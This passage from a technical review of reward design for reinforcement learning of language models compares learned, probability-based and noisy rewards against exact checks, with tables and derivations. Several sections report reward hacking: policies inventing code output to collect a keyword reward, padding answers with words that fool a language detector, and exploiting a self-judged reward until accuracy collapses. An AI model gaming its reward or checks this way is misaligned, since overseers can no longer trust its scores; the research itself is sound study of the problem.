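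The link is even weaker for grant abstracts. One generated abstract, for a proposal on ageing blood stem cells, reports that the team has identified the gene Zfp335 as essential to young stem cells and has preliminary data showing that the gene works poorly in old ones. The policy had only the title, so it invented this work, yet the abstract fooled all five language models and most of the human evaluators. A real abstract is valuable partly because its findings are real, which neither a judge nor a reader can check from the text. As a next step, Bou and colleagues propose giving real results to both the policy and the judge.

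The evaluators also judged only which abstract was generated, not which proposal was better or more likely to work. The references are a mixture of strong and weak proposals, and a policy that matches them perfectly will produce the same mixture. An abstract much better than any in the dataset would be easy to recognise as different, so an adversarial reward would discourage it. RARO's prompt asks its judge for the better answer, but the judge is still rewarded for picking the reference.

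A high score from a judge doesn't guarantee close imitation either. In Chi and colleagues' experiments, the 14-billion-parameter policy's answers averaged 439 tokens on the main test set, compared with 329 for GPT-5 and 319 after SFT. A judge should be able to learn such an obvious difference in length. GPT-4o still scored this policy slightly above GPT-5 (52.1 against 51.7), and a preference for longer answers may have contributed.

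### The cost of a judge larger than the policy

The best judges were about 7 times the policy's size on multiplication, 19 times on Countdown-Code and 4 times on the chemistry task. The main resource they require is memory. Training with Adam, the usual optimiser, takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, which is about 27 gigabytes for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and 512 gigabytes for a 32-billion-parameter judge. An averaged copy of the judge, used to compute rewards, takes additional memory.

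The difference in computation is smaller, because the judge processes a short answer and generates one token, while the policy may generate thousands. The computation needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its parameters multiplied by the tokens it processes. If the policy generates 2,000 tokens and the judge processes 200, the 32-billion-parameter judge needs about 1.9 times as much computation per rollout as the policy. The judge can also process all 200 tokens at once, while the policy has to generate its tokens one by one. The 235-billion-parameter NIH judge uses only 22 billion parameters per token, so it needs less computation per token than the 32-billion-parameter policy, but all of its parameters still have to fit in memory. After training, the developer can discard the judge and run the small policy alone.

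Part of RAL's improvement may come from what its large judge already knew, since a 32-billion-parameter model can probably check simple arithmetic before seeing any reference answers. Developers who can run such a judge could compare RAL with a method that takes less compute, in which the large model solves the prompts and the small one is trained on its solutions, including the reasoning. If a task is too hard for the largest available judge to assess, developers can't fix this by switching to a larger one.

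## Using the probability of the reference answer as the reward

If a policy reasons before it answers, the developer can compute the reward with the policy itself, without an embedding model, classifier or judge. The developer samples a reasoning trace and replaces the policy's answer with the reference answer. The reward is the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer after that trace, which can be computed in one pass.

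Unlike most adversarial judges, this reward scores the reasoning and never evaluates an answer that the policy wrote.

### Why the reward equals exact match on average

Write z for the trace, y for the policy's own answer and g for the reference answer. The exact-match reward, written 1[y = g], has this average over the answers that the policy might write after z:

Σ over y of π(y | x, z) · 1[y = g] = π(g | x, z).

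Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use the right-hand side directly as the reward and call the method VeriFree. If g is the only correct answer, VeriFree has the same objective as training with a verifier.

Suppose 25% of the policy's traces are sound and lead to g with probability 0.8, while the other 75% are flawed and lead to g with probability 0.2. The average exact-match reward is 0.25 · 0.8 + 0.75 · 0.2 = 0.35. VeriFree's reward is the probability itself, 0.8 or 0.2, which also averages 0.35, but its variance is 0.07 instead of 0.23. Exact match sometimes gives a sound trace a reward of 0 and a flawed one a reward of 1, depending on which answer the policy samples. Zhou and colleagues prove that removing this randomness never increases the variance of the estimated gradient.

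The difference matters most on hard questions. Suppose four traces give g probabilities of 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. All four sampled answers will be wrong 83% of the time, and exact match will then produce no update, while VeriFree can still rank the traces by these probabilities.

The gradient of VeriFree's objective is the average over traces of

π(g | x, z) · [∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(g | x, z)].

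The first term in the brackets makes good traces more likely. The second is SFT on the reference answer, with the answer placed after the policy's own reasoning and the loss weighted by the reward. Without that weight, a trace that ends with a count of 7 apples would still train the policy to answer "6". In practice, VeriFree subtracts the average reward of the other traces in the group from the reward in the first term. Leaving out this subtraction lowered accuracy by more than 3 points.

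The position of the cut between trace and answer also matters, because the same characters can be split into different tokens depending on what follows them. Zhou and colleagues cut just before the final bracket of the tag that opens the answer, where the text is always tokenized the same way. Cutting after the whole tag made training unstable.

### VeriFree against a trained verifier

Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, with eight traces per question. They kept only questions whose reference answers were shorter than seven tokens. The comparison runs used a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained on data from Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether two answers are equivalent. The table gives accuracy in percent on three multiple-choice benchmarks.

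| Benchmark and model | Before training | Trained verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, 1.7B | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, 4B | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| SuperGPQA, 8B | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| GPQA, 1.7B | 17.7 | 36.4 | 30.3 |
| GPQA, 4B | 24.7 | 44.4 | 42.4 |
| GPQA, 8B | 38.9 | 43.9 | 44.4 |

VeriFree and training with a verifier gave similar results, except that VeriFree did worse with the smallest model on GPQA. Results in mathematics were uneven. On the Minerva benchmark, VeriFree lowered the 8B model's accuracy from 38.2% to 30.5%, while training with the verifier raised it to 39.0%. The verifier can make mistakes, so matching its results is not the same as matching those of a ground-truth reward.

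### Product, mean or logarithm

A reference answer usually has several tokens, and its probability is the product of the token probabilities. One unlikely token can make this product tiny, so *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean instead. Traces A and B below are the paper's example, and trace C is added for contrast.

| Trace | Token probabilities | Product | Mean | Log of product |
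|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.0063 | 0.537 | −5.07 |
| B | 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.0315 | 0.550 | −3.46 |
| C | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.0640 | 0.400 | −2.75 |

B's product is five times A's, but their means are almost equal. GRPO would remove this difference, since both the product and the mean are linear in the first token's probability when the other two probabilities are fixed. The choice between product and mean matters more when the probabilities of several tokens vary. C has the highest product and the lowest mean, so in a GRPO group of these three traces its advantage is +1.27 under the product and −1.41 under the mean.

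Which ranking is better depends on what the unlikely token is. The high means of A and B are appropriate if the policy would just have started with a synonym, but they are too high if the token is the digit that determines whether the answer is correct. In a ten-token answer, a wrong digit lowers the mean by at most 0.1, as long as the other tokens remain likely.

The logarithm ranks traces in the same order as the product but spaces them differently. If the probability of the reference answer falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the product drops by less than 0.01, while the logarithm drops by 4.6.

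### RLPR's results

RLPR also computes the mean probability of the reference answer without any reasoning, subtracts it from the reward and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The subtraction alone doesn't change GRPO's advantages, but the clipping can, because it gives a reward of 0 to every trace that makes the reference answer less likely than it would be without reasoning. RLPR also drops prompts whose rewards barely vary within the group.

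Yu and colleagues trained on questions from outside mathematics, 77,000 in total. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks, three of them mathematical.

| Training | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 35.6 | 40.9 |
| Rule-based verifier | 25.3 | 38.5 | 52.6 |
| Trained verifier | not tested | not tested | 52.0 |
| VeriFree | not tested | not tested | 49.4 |
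| RLPR | 26.0 | 42.3 | 53.6 |

RLPR's lead is clear on Llama and about one point on the other two models. When Yu and colleagues replaced the mean with the product, Qwen's score on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the 41.4% it had before training. VeriFree also uses the product but reached 47.6% on the same test, probably because it limits answers to fewer than seven tokens.

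### Agreement with human labels

Yu and colleagues also checked the reward directly. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from a public model, had people mark each response as right or wrong, and kept 50 mathematical and 50 general prompts that had both right and wrong responses. They computed the reward's ROC-AUC, the chance that a right response scores higher than a wrong one, counting ties as half.

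According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in verifiers, the mean-probability reward scored about 0.90 on general questions, compared with 0.61 for the rule-based verifier and 0.69 for the trained verifier. If the rules never accepted a wrong answer, 0.61 would mean that they recognised only 22% of the right ones. On mathematics, where answers have a standard form, the rule-based verifier scored 0.95, the probability reward about the same, and the trained verifier 0.92. Even a half-billion-parameter Qwen model gave better scores than the trained verifier in both areas.

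This is good evidence that the reward can rank ordinary responses, but weaker evidence of how it behaves in training, where the policy moves towards whatever traces score highest.

### The lower bound behind JEPO

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, start from the likelihood of the reference answer. The policy's overall probability of writing g is the average of π(g | x, z) over its traces. SFT would maximise the logarithm of that average, but a few sampled traces do not give an unbiased estimate of its gradient. Jensen's inequality provides a substitute that they can estimate:

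log(average of π(g | x, z)) ≥ average of log π(g | x, z).

Maximising the right-hand side means using log π(g | x, z) as the reward and adding SFT on the reference answer with a constant weight of 1. JEPO (Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization) tightens the bound by averaging the probabilities of several traces before taking the logarithm.

The tighter bound can change which policy looks better. The table compares the earlier policy, which mixes sound and flawed traces, to a steady policy whose traces all lead to g with probability 0.3.

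| Quantity | Mixed policy | Steady policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing g | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Its logarithm | −1.05 | −1.20 |
| Bound with one trace | −1.26 | −1.20 |
| Bound with two traces | −1.18 | −1.20 |

The mixed policy is right more often, but the one-trace bound is higher for the steady policy because the logarithm gives flawed traces very low values. The two-trace bound ranks the policies correctly. In JEPO, a trace's advantage is the change in the logarithm of the group's average probability when that trace is included. If four traces have probabilities of 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the first has an advantage of +0.56 and the others have −0.13 each.

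Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On competition mathematics with short answers, JEPO with four traces per question matched reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. They then trained the 70B model on about 22,000 harder problems. The checker could not handle the reference answer for at least 40% of these. JEPO improved the model more slowly than the checker's reward did when the checker alone graded the answers, but it did slightly better when a language model also graded the answers that the checker had rejected.

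Tang and colleagues' last dataset consisted of proofs, which the checker could not handle at all. After the same number of passes over the data, models trained with JEPO assigned held-out reference proofs a higher likelihood than models trained with SFT, at both model sizes. However, JEPO generates four traces for every proof, so it needs far more computation per pass. Removing the SFT term made JEPO plateau at a worse level. They did not assess the proofs the models wrote.

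### Partial credit for different wording

All these rewards depend on one exact string. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, instead reward the answer y that the policy actually wrote. They ask how likely the reference answer is after the kinds of reasoning that lead to y. With traces z₁ to z_M from the same group, the conditional expectation reward (CER) is

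r(y) = Σⱼ π(y | x, zⱼ) · π(g | x, zⱼ) / Σⱼ π(y | x, zⱼ).

This is a weighted average of the reference answer's probabilities, and traces that make y likely count more. One of their examples is the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with the reference answer "No". Suppose three traces give these probabilities:

| Answer | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Trace 3 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
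| Quantum physics is not deterministic | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Yes | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.09 |

The paraphrase gets practically the same reward as the reference because the same reasoning leads to both. Exact match would give it 0.

CER has the same average reward as exact match for any given policy. The updates still differ because training treats each reward as a fixed number, so a paraphrase that gets a high reward becomes more likely.

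CER measures which answers the policy gives after similar reasoning, even if their meanings differ. In one training example where the correct count was 14, an answer of 14 received a reward of 0.752, 13 received 0.313 and 94 received 0.00004. Xiao and colleagues attribute the reward for 13 to its closeness to 14, but the same result would be expected if the policy often gave either answer after similar reasoning. If every trace gives the reference answer the same probability, all answers get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from it.

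They trained Qwen3 base models on either 50,000 university-level questions in subjects other than mathematics or 7,500 mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks, four of which test mathematics.

| Reward | General data, 4B | General data, 8B | Mathematics, 4B | Mathematics, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 44.7 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 | 45.5 | 48.5 |
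| Trained verifier | 47.7 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 50.3 |
| Rule-based verifier | 47.6 | 51.7 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
| CER | 48.7 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 50.8 |
| CER and rules, averaged | 49.0 | 52.5 | 48.2 | 51.4 |

CER nearly matched the rule-based reward on mathematics, where rules come close to a ground-truth reward, and scored about a point higher on general data. Training with CER took 67 hours when the formula used all 16 traces, compared with 58 for the trained verifier. With four traces it took 56 hours, and the 4B model still averaged 48.0.

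VeriFree did worse here than in its own paper, trailing the trained verifier by 2.8 and 3.4 points on general data. *Checking the Checkers* warns that scores for the same method are hard to compare across papers because they use different graders. On MMLU-Pro, VeriFree's 4B model scored 58.7% here and 63.5% in the original paper, but different graders are unlikely to explain that gap because the test is multiple-choice. Different training questions and settings are a more plausible cause.

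### Short answers and long answers

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained the 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with each way of combining the token probabilities. Two datasets, MATH and DeepScaleR, had short mathematical answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model always picks the most probable token.

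| Model and dataset | Before training | Exact match | Product | Mean | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 17.1 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 43.3 |
| Qwen, MATH | 21.2 | 55.9 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 10.1 | 28.6 | 31.8 | 30.8 | 32.4 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 14.0 | 38.3 | 38.7 | 39.2 | 37.9 |

All the probability rewards did about as well as exact match, which is close to a ground-truth reward for such answers. But the log-probability reward did worse when the model sampled its answers at random, with Qwen scoring 44.2% on MATH compared with 55.4% for exact match. The logarithm heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so the policy spreads its probability over several plausible answers. The best answer often remains the most probable, but the model picks the others more often when sampling at random.

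The other two datasets had long answers, namely mathematical proofs and replies to everyday instructions (Alpaca). Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured perplexity on held-out reference answers. A perplexity of 3 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Model and dataset | Before training | Product | Mean | Logarithm | SFT |
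|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.78 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | 4.84 | 2.59 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | 3.66 | 2.46 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

The product of the token probabilities failed as a reward because it is tiny for a long text. If each of 200 tokens has probability 0.9, the product is about 0.0000000007. A trace that raises every token's probability to 0.91 makes the whole answer nine times as likely, but the reward rises by less than a hundred-millionth. The logarithm of the product rises by 2.2, from −21.1 to −18.9.

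Using the log-probability as the reward matched SFT but did not beat it, and the policy practically stopped reasoning. Llama's traces on proofs shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. With almost no reasoning left to reward, nearly all the learning came from the SFT term. Before training, longer traces tended to make the reference answer less likely, which may have started the decline. Penalties for short traces or for moving away from the original model preserved the reasoning but lowered the likelihood of the reference answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tried first training the model to predict reference answers after its own traces. The reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the model still only matched SFT.

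Tang and colleagues did beat SFT on proofs, with larger models and about ten times as much training. Reasoning may therefore help with long answers only after training that takes far more compute than SFT. Kwiatkowski and colleagues raise another possibility, that separate reasoning adds little because the model can work things out as it writes a long answer. A written proof, for example, already contains its own steps.

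Both studies evaluated models on long answers by the likelihood of the reference answers, so a model that wrote better proofs would not score higher unless it also made the reference proofs more likely.

### Paraphrases and a changing scorer

A sound trace gets too little reward if the policy would word its conclusion differently from the reference. This does less harm if it reduces every trace's reward by the same factor. Suppose one trace leads to a right answer 90% of the time and another 30%, and the policy uses the reference's wording in a tenth of those right answers. The rewards are 0.09 and 0.03, which GRPO turns into the same advantages as 0.9 and 0.3. But if the weaker trace uses the reference's vocabulary and so leads to the reference's wording in half of its right answers, its reward is 0.15, higher than the better trace's 0.09.

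Zhou and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving VeriFree several equivalent forms of each mathematical answer, which improved accuracy only slightly. Mathematical answers have few common forms, so the loss in accuracy could be larger for answers in ordinary prose. *DARL* (2026) starts from the same kind of reward and aims to encourage more diverse answers.

The reward also changes during training, because the policy computes it. The score for the same trace may rise from 0.2 to 0.6 because the policy has learned to draw the right conclusion or because it has memorised the reference answer. A policy that has memorised the answer gives it a high probability after any trace, so the reward no longer favours good reasoning. Tang and colleagues suspect that a heavily weighted SFT term encourages such memorisation when answers are short. A rising average reward is therefore weak evidence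 of progress without a test on new questions.

The prompt's format can affect the result. In a test by Yu and colleagues with a 3-billion-parameter model, VeriFree's accuracy was 8 points lower under one of three prompt templates, whereas RLPR gave similar results under all three. A developer could keep the scorer fixed by using a frozen copy of the policy, but the reward would no longer equal the current policy's exact-match rate.

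### When to choose this reward

The probability of the reference answer suits tasks whose answers are short, take some reasoning to reach and have few acceptable wordings, such as a chemical name, a legal category or a quantity with units. It is more sensitive to a changed digit or name than an embedding distance is, at least with the product or the logarithm. It is also simpler than an adversarial judge, because the developer doesn't have to train a second model or keep the two in balance. If some of the questions have a reliable automatic check, the developer can use that check for them and the probability reward for the rest, as Tang and colleagues did.

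A judge has an advantage over CER when a question has many different correct answers, because it can accept a solution unlike the reference. CER can accept such a solution only if the policy reaches it and the reference by similar reasoning.

For translations, letters and other long texts, current evidence favours plain SFT over a probability reward, because SFT reaches the same likelihood with much less compute. If the policy writes no reasoning before the answer, the reward has no reasoning to compare, and JEPO's update reduces to SFT. Improving the text that the policy itself writes requires a reward that scores that text, such as an embedding distance, feature matching or a judge.

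## How learned rewards compare with ground-truth rewards

Several of the rewards described so far trained a policy about as well as a ground-truth reward did, even though they sometimes score a wrong answer above a right one. This can happen because training averages over thousands of rollouts, so scoring errors largely cancel unless they consistently favour one kind of wrong answer. Some models also improve under almost any reward, which can make a useless reward look as good as an exact check.

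### Why a noisy reward can point the right way

Suppose a reward is 1 if it accepts an answer and 0 if it doesn't. It accepts correct answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. If a share c of the rollouts for a prompt is correct, the average reward is ca + (1 − c)b. Subtracting that average, as GRPO does, leaves

(1 − c)(a − b) for correct answers, on average, and −c(a − b) for wrong ones.

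An exact check has a = 1 and b = 0, which gives 1 − c for correct answers and −c for wrong ones. The noisy reward multiplies both values by a − b. If the reward accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, a − b is positive and the average update still makes correct answers more likely.

If a judge accepts correct answers at a rate of 0.9 and wrong ones at a rate of 0.3, the gap is 0.6. When half of the rollouts are correct, the average reward is also 0.6, so correct answers score on average 0.3 above it and wrong ones 0.3 below. With an exact check, both differences would be 0.5. Acceptance rates like these are realistic for a weak judge. *Checking the Checkers* cites a language-model verifier that accepted about 84% of correct answers and 34% of wrong ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

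GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the update but not its direction. In a large group with half of the rollouts correct, the average advantages of right and wrong answers differ by 1.22 under the noisy reward and by 2 under the exact one. If 10% are correct, the differences are 1.25 and 3.33, respectively. Noise therefore weakens the update most on hard prompts, where the noisy reward accepts more wrong answers than right ones.

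Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for the share w of wrong answers to a prompt:

dw/dt = −η · (a − b)/σ · w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy reward. If the gap is positive, w falls towards zero; if it is negative, w rises towards 1. They conclude that noise changes the rate of learning but not its fate. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with artificial noise, accuracy rose for positive gaps and fell for negative ones. The equation also gives dw/dt = 0 at w = 1, so a prompt that the policy never answers correctly teaches it nothing.

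The rate at which errors shrink can matter a lot when training has a fixed length. Late in training, w shrinks as 1/t² with an exact check, but only as 1/t if the reward sometimes rejects correct answers. Reducing the remaining errors tenfold then takes about 10 times as many steps, rather than about 3 times as many.

With a KL penalty, noise also affects the final accuracy. The best policy under the penalty is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β), so an exact check multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), while the noisy reward multiplies them by exp(0.6/β). For a policy that starts at 50% accuracy, with β = 0.5, the final accuracy is 88% with the exact check and 77% with the noisy reward. Lowering β to 0.3 would raise the noisy run to 88%.

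### Random and systematic errors

The derivation assumes that errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Systematic errors depend on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. *Checking the Checkers*, which covers 58 studies, concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often errors occur.

Two rewards with the same acceptance rates can train policies to different accuracies. Suppose 50 of 100 rollouts are correct, and the reward accepts 45 of these and 15 of the wrong ones. If the errors are random, every wrong answer has an average reward of 0.3, and training gradually removes them all. If the errors are systematic, the reward always accepts the same 15 wrong answers, perhaps because they end in the right digit. A policy that keeps only the accepted answers, in their original proportions,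 is right in 45 of 60 cases, or 75%. Accuracy stops there because every rollout now gets a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero.

Most errors in rewards built from reference answers are systematic. A frozen embedding model always gives the same text the same score, so it keeps overrating the same wrong answers. A judge trained alongside the policy can correct such errors, but it can also develop new ones.

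Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested both kinds of error by adding them to an exact check. Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B learned to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the exact check. Random errors slowed training but mostly left the final accuracy unchanged.

The near-miss experiment is the closest to using an embedding distance as the reward. In it, the check also accepted wrong answers within a fixed percentage of the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly all of the policy's wrong answers, and accuracy levelled off well below 90%. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer reduced the initial error rate but led to a worse outcome, especially for OLMo, probably because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate.

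Other runs rewarded any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy added it and mostly kept reasoning correctly, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the policy began to write code and invent the code's output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the exact check.

Egashira and colleagues predict such outcomes by averaging the ground-truth advantages of the outputs that contain the word. If four outputs have advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1 and the word occurs only in the second, the average is −1. Common phrases with a negative average led to collapse, and those with a positive average led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative average did little harm, because the policy used them less and less.

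Systematic rejections of correct answers were less damaging. When the check rejected everything in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

### Studies that find tolerance

The most favourable evidence comes from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026). They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and inverted all the unit-test results in a group of rollouts with a set probability, the noise rate. At noise rates up to 20%, the final score was within 1 point of the run without noise, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower. The confidence interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so the true loss at that rate could exceed 1 point.

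Inverting the rewards of a whole group is a mild form of noise. It reverses every advantage A in the group, so if it happens with probability p, the average update is (1 − 2p)A. At p = 0.2, the average update is still 60% of the exact one, and each group's ranking is either correct or fully reversed. Inverting individual rollouts at a rate of 10% affects 57% of groups of eight, because 1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57. Inverting individual rollouts at this rate lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while inverting 10% of whole groups lowered it to 0.891.

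Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language-model judges that predicted whether each test would pass. The untrained policy scored 0.487. Training against a 30-billion-parameter judge raised the score to 0.871, which was 93% of the improvement from training with real tests. A 4-billion-parameter judge raised it to 0.704, 53% of that improvement, before the score declined. They did only one training run with each judge. All their runs also kept an accurate penalty for answers without a code block, so some of the improvement may be in formatting.

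*Checking the Checkers* reports a similar result from Lv and colleagues (2025), who inverted the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. However, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30% noise, although the theory predicts only slower learning. The paper also cites El Mansouri and colleagues (2026), who found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They used a fixed training length and a KL penalty, both of which make noise more harmful. They also trained without GRPO's clipping, and restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

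### Studies that find harm

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied wrong reference answers instead of inverted rewards. They started from a public dataset of supposedly incorrect answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to mathematics problems. Using GPT-5 Pro and manual checks, they found that many of these answers were correct, for example because a problem had a second valid answer. They removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong reference answers.

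Training the same model on these labels gave scores 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones. It did no better than training with a reward for any boxed answer, right or wrong. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. Five modified versions of GRPO, some designed for noisy rewards, did not recover the lost points when half the labels were wrong.

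Ordinary human errors caused the same problem. In a random sample of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, 372 needed correction. Training on the corrected examples raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters.

The type of error mostly explains why these results differ from Plesner's. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt came up, so the policy usually got the right reward for it. A wrong label stays the same each time its prompt comes up, so a correct answer to that prompt never earns a reward, one particular wrong answer always does, and the gap a − b is always negative. The average gap across all prompts can still be positive, but the policy then has to learn enough from the other prompts to outweigh the mislabeled ones.

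Zhu and Kang's wrong labels were also mistakes that the policy already tended to make. The policy could match them without learning anything new, so its average reward was 149% higher on them than on correct labels. Lv's inverted rewards favoured all wrong answers equally, so there was no single mistake to reinforce, which probably explains some of the tolerance.

Studies of random noise show that training doesn't need a perfect reward. But an embedding or classifier that overrates certain mistakes is more like a consistently wrong label than a random flip, so developers can't use those studies to judge whether a particular learned reward is good enough.

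### Improvement from random rewards

A policy can improve even when the reward contains no information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on five rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
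| An answer labelled as incorrect | 24.1 |
| Chance, with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

A random reward thus achieved 74% of the gain from a ground-truth reward. A paper could have reported that a learned reward with the same gain nearly matched RLVR. The result didn't hold for Llama 3 or OLMo2, where random and incorrect rewards mostly left accuracy flat or lowered it. The effect was also much weaker on AIME 2025, a competition newer than the models, where rewards other than ground truth changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

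Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, which it could not run, and these answers were right far more often than the rest. Training with the random reward raised the share to over 90%. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 36.8% to 15.2%. This difference in how well models use code also helps explain why rewarding the word "python" improved Qwen2.5-Math but made Egashira's models much worse at arithmetic, since they did worse when they used code.

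The random advantages average to zero, so something else must push the policy in one direction. Shao and colleagues first suggested GRPO's clipping rule as a hypothesis, then made it their main explanation in a 2026 revision. With a typical limit of 20%, a token's probability can't move more than 20% up or down from its value when the rollout was sampled. A token with probability 0.1 can move between 0.08 and 0.12. A token with probability 0.9 can't fall below 0.72, but its upper limit of 1.08 has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore blocks some decreases for likely tokens but no increases, so behaviors that are already common become more common. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, accuracy no longer improved reliably and instead rose or fell by chance.

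Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with random, inverted and wrong-label rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark that the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers through which training with spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to recalling answers.

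*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping account, arguing that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are and that the bias is too small to act as a learning signal. It also reports gains in some models outside the Qwen family. More than one explanation could be true, since a model could recall an answer while writing code, and the studies used different prompts and settings. The gain from incorrect labels has a simpler partial explanation. Zhu and Kang cleaned the dataset from that experiment, and about a sixth of its "incorrect" labels were right.

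### What a claim of parity needs

Researchers should test a learned reward on more than one model family. Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. If a reward works on Qwen but fails on Llama, the improvement may come from Qwen's earlier training.

Training with a random reward, or one that checks only the format, measures how much accuracy improves without a reward for the answer's content. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) compares a format reward with a reward for agreeing with the model's most common answer. On multiplication, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% with the agreement reward and to 82.6% with the format reward. On linear equations, it rose from 44.0% to 60.0% with agreement and to 55.3% with format. Learning the format therefore accounts for about a fifth of the gain on multiplication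 and 70% of the gain on equations.

The untrained model also needs a good prompt, because a low starting score can make any training look effective. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat the same model with a few worked examples in its prompt, a method that needs no training.

A comparison that leaves out SFT can't show that the learned reward was worth building. Researchers should also tune SFT as carefully as they tune the learned reward.

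How a learned reward compares with a ground-truth reward can depend on how long training lasts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics with two different rewards, keeping everything else equal. One reward was an exact check, and the other was the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether its own answer was correct. Over the same number of updates, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% with both rewards. When they trained with the second reward for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. Their method uses no reference answers, but the same could happen with any reward that the policy can learn to exploit.

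Choosing a checkpoint by its test score can also inflate the reported accuracy. If a developer tests ten checkpoints with a true accuracy of 85%, each on 800 new problems, the best will score about 87% on average. Choosing this way also relies on ground-truth checks that would be missing in practice. Fixing the final training step in advance makes the comparison fairer.

Finally, failing to find a difference is not evidence that two rewards are equally good. With 800 test problems and accuracies near 85%, the difference between two models has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, before counting variation between training runs. Researchers who claim parity should report how large a loss their results rule out.

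### The comparisons side by side

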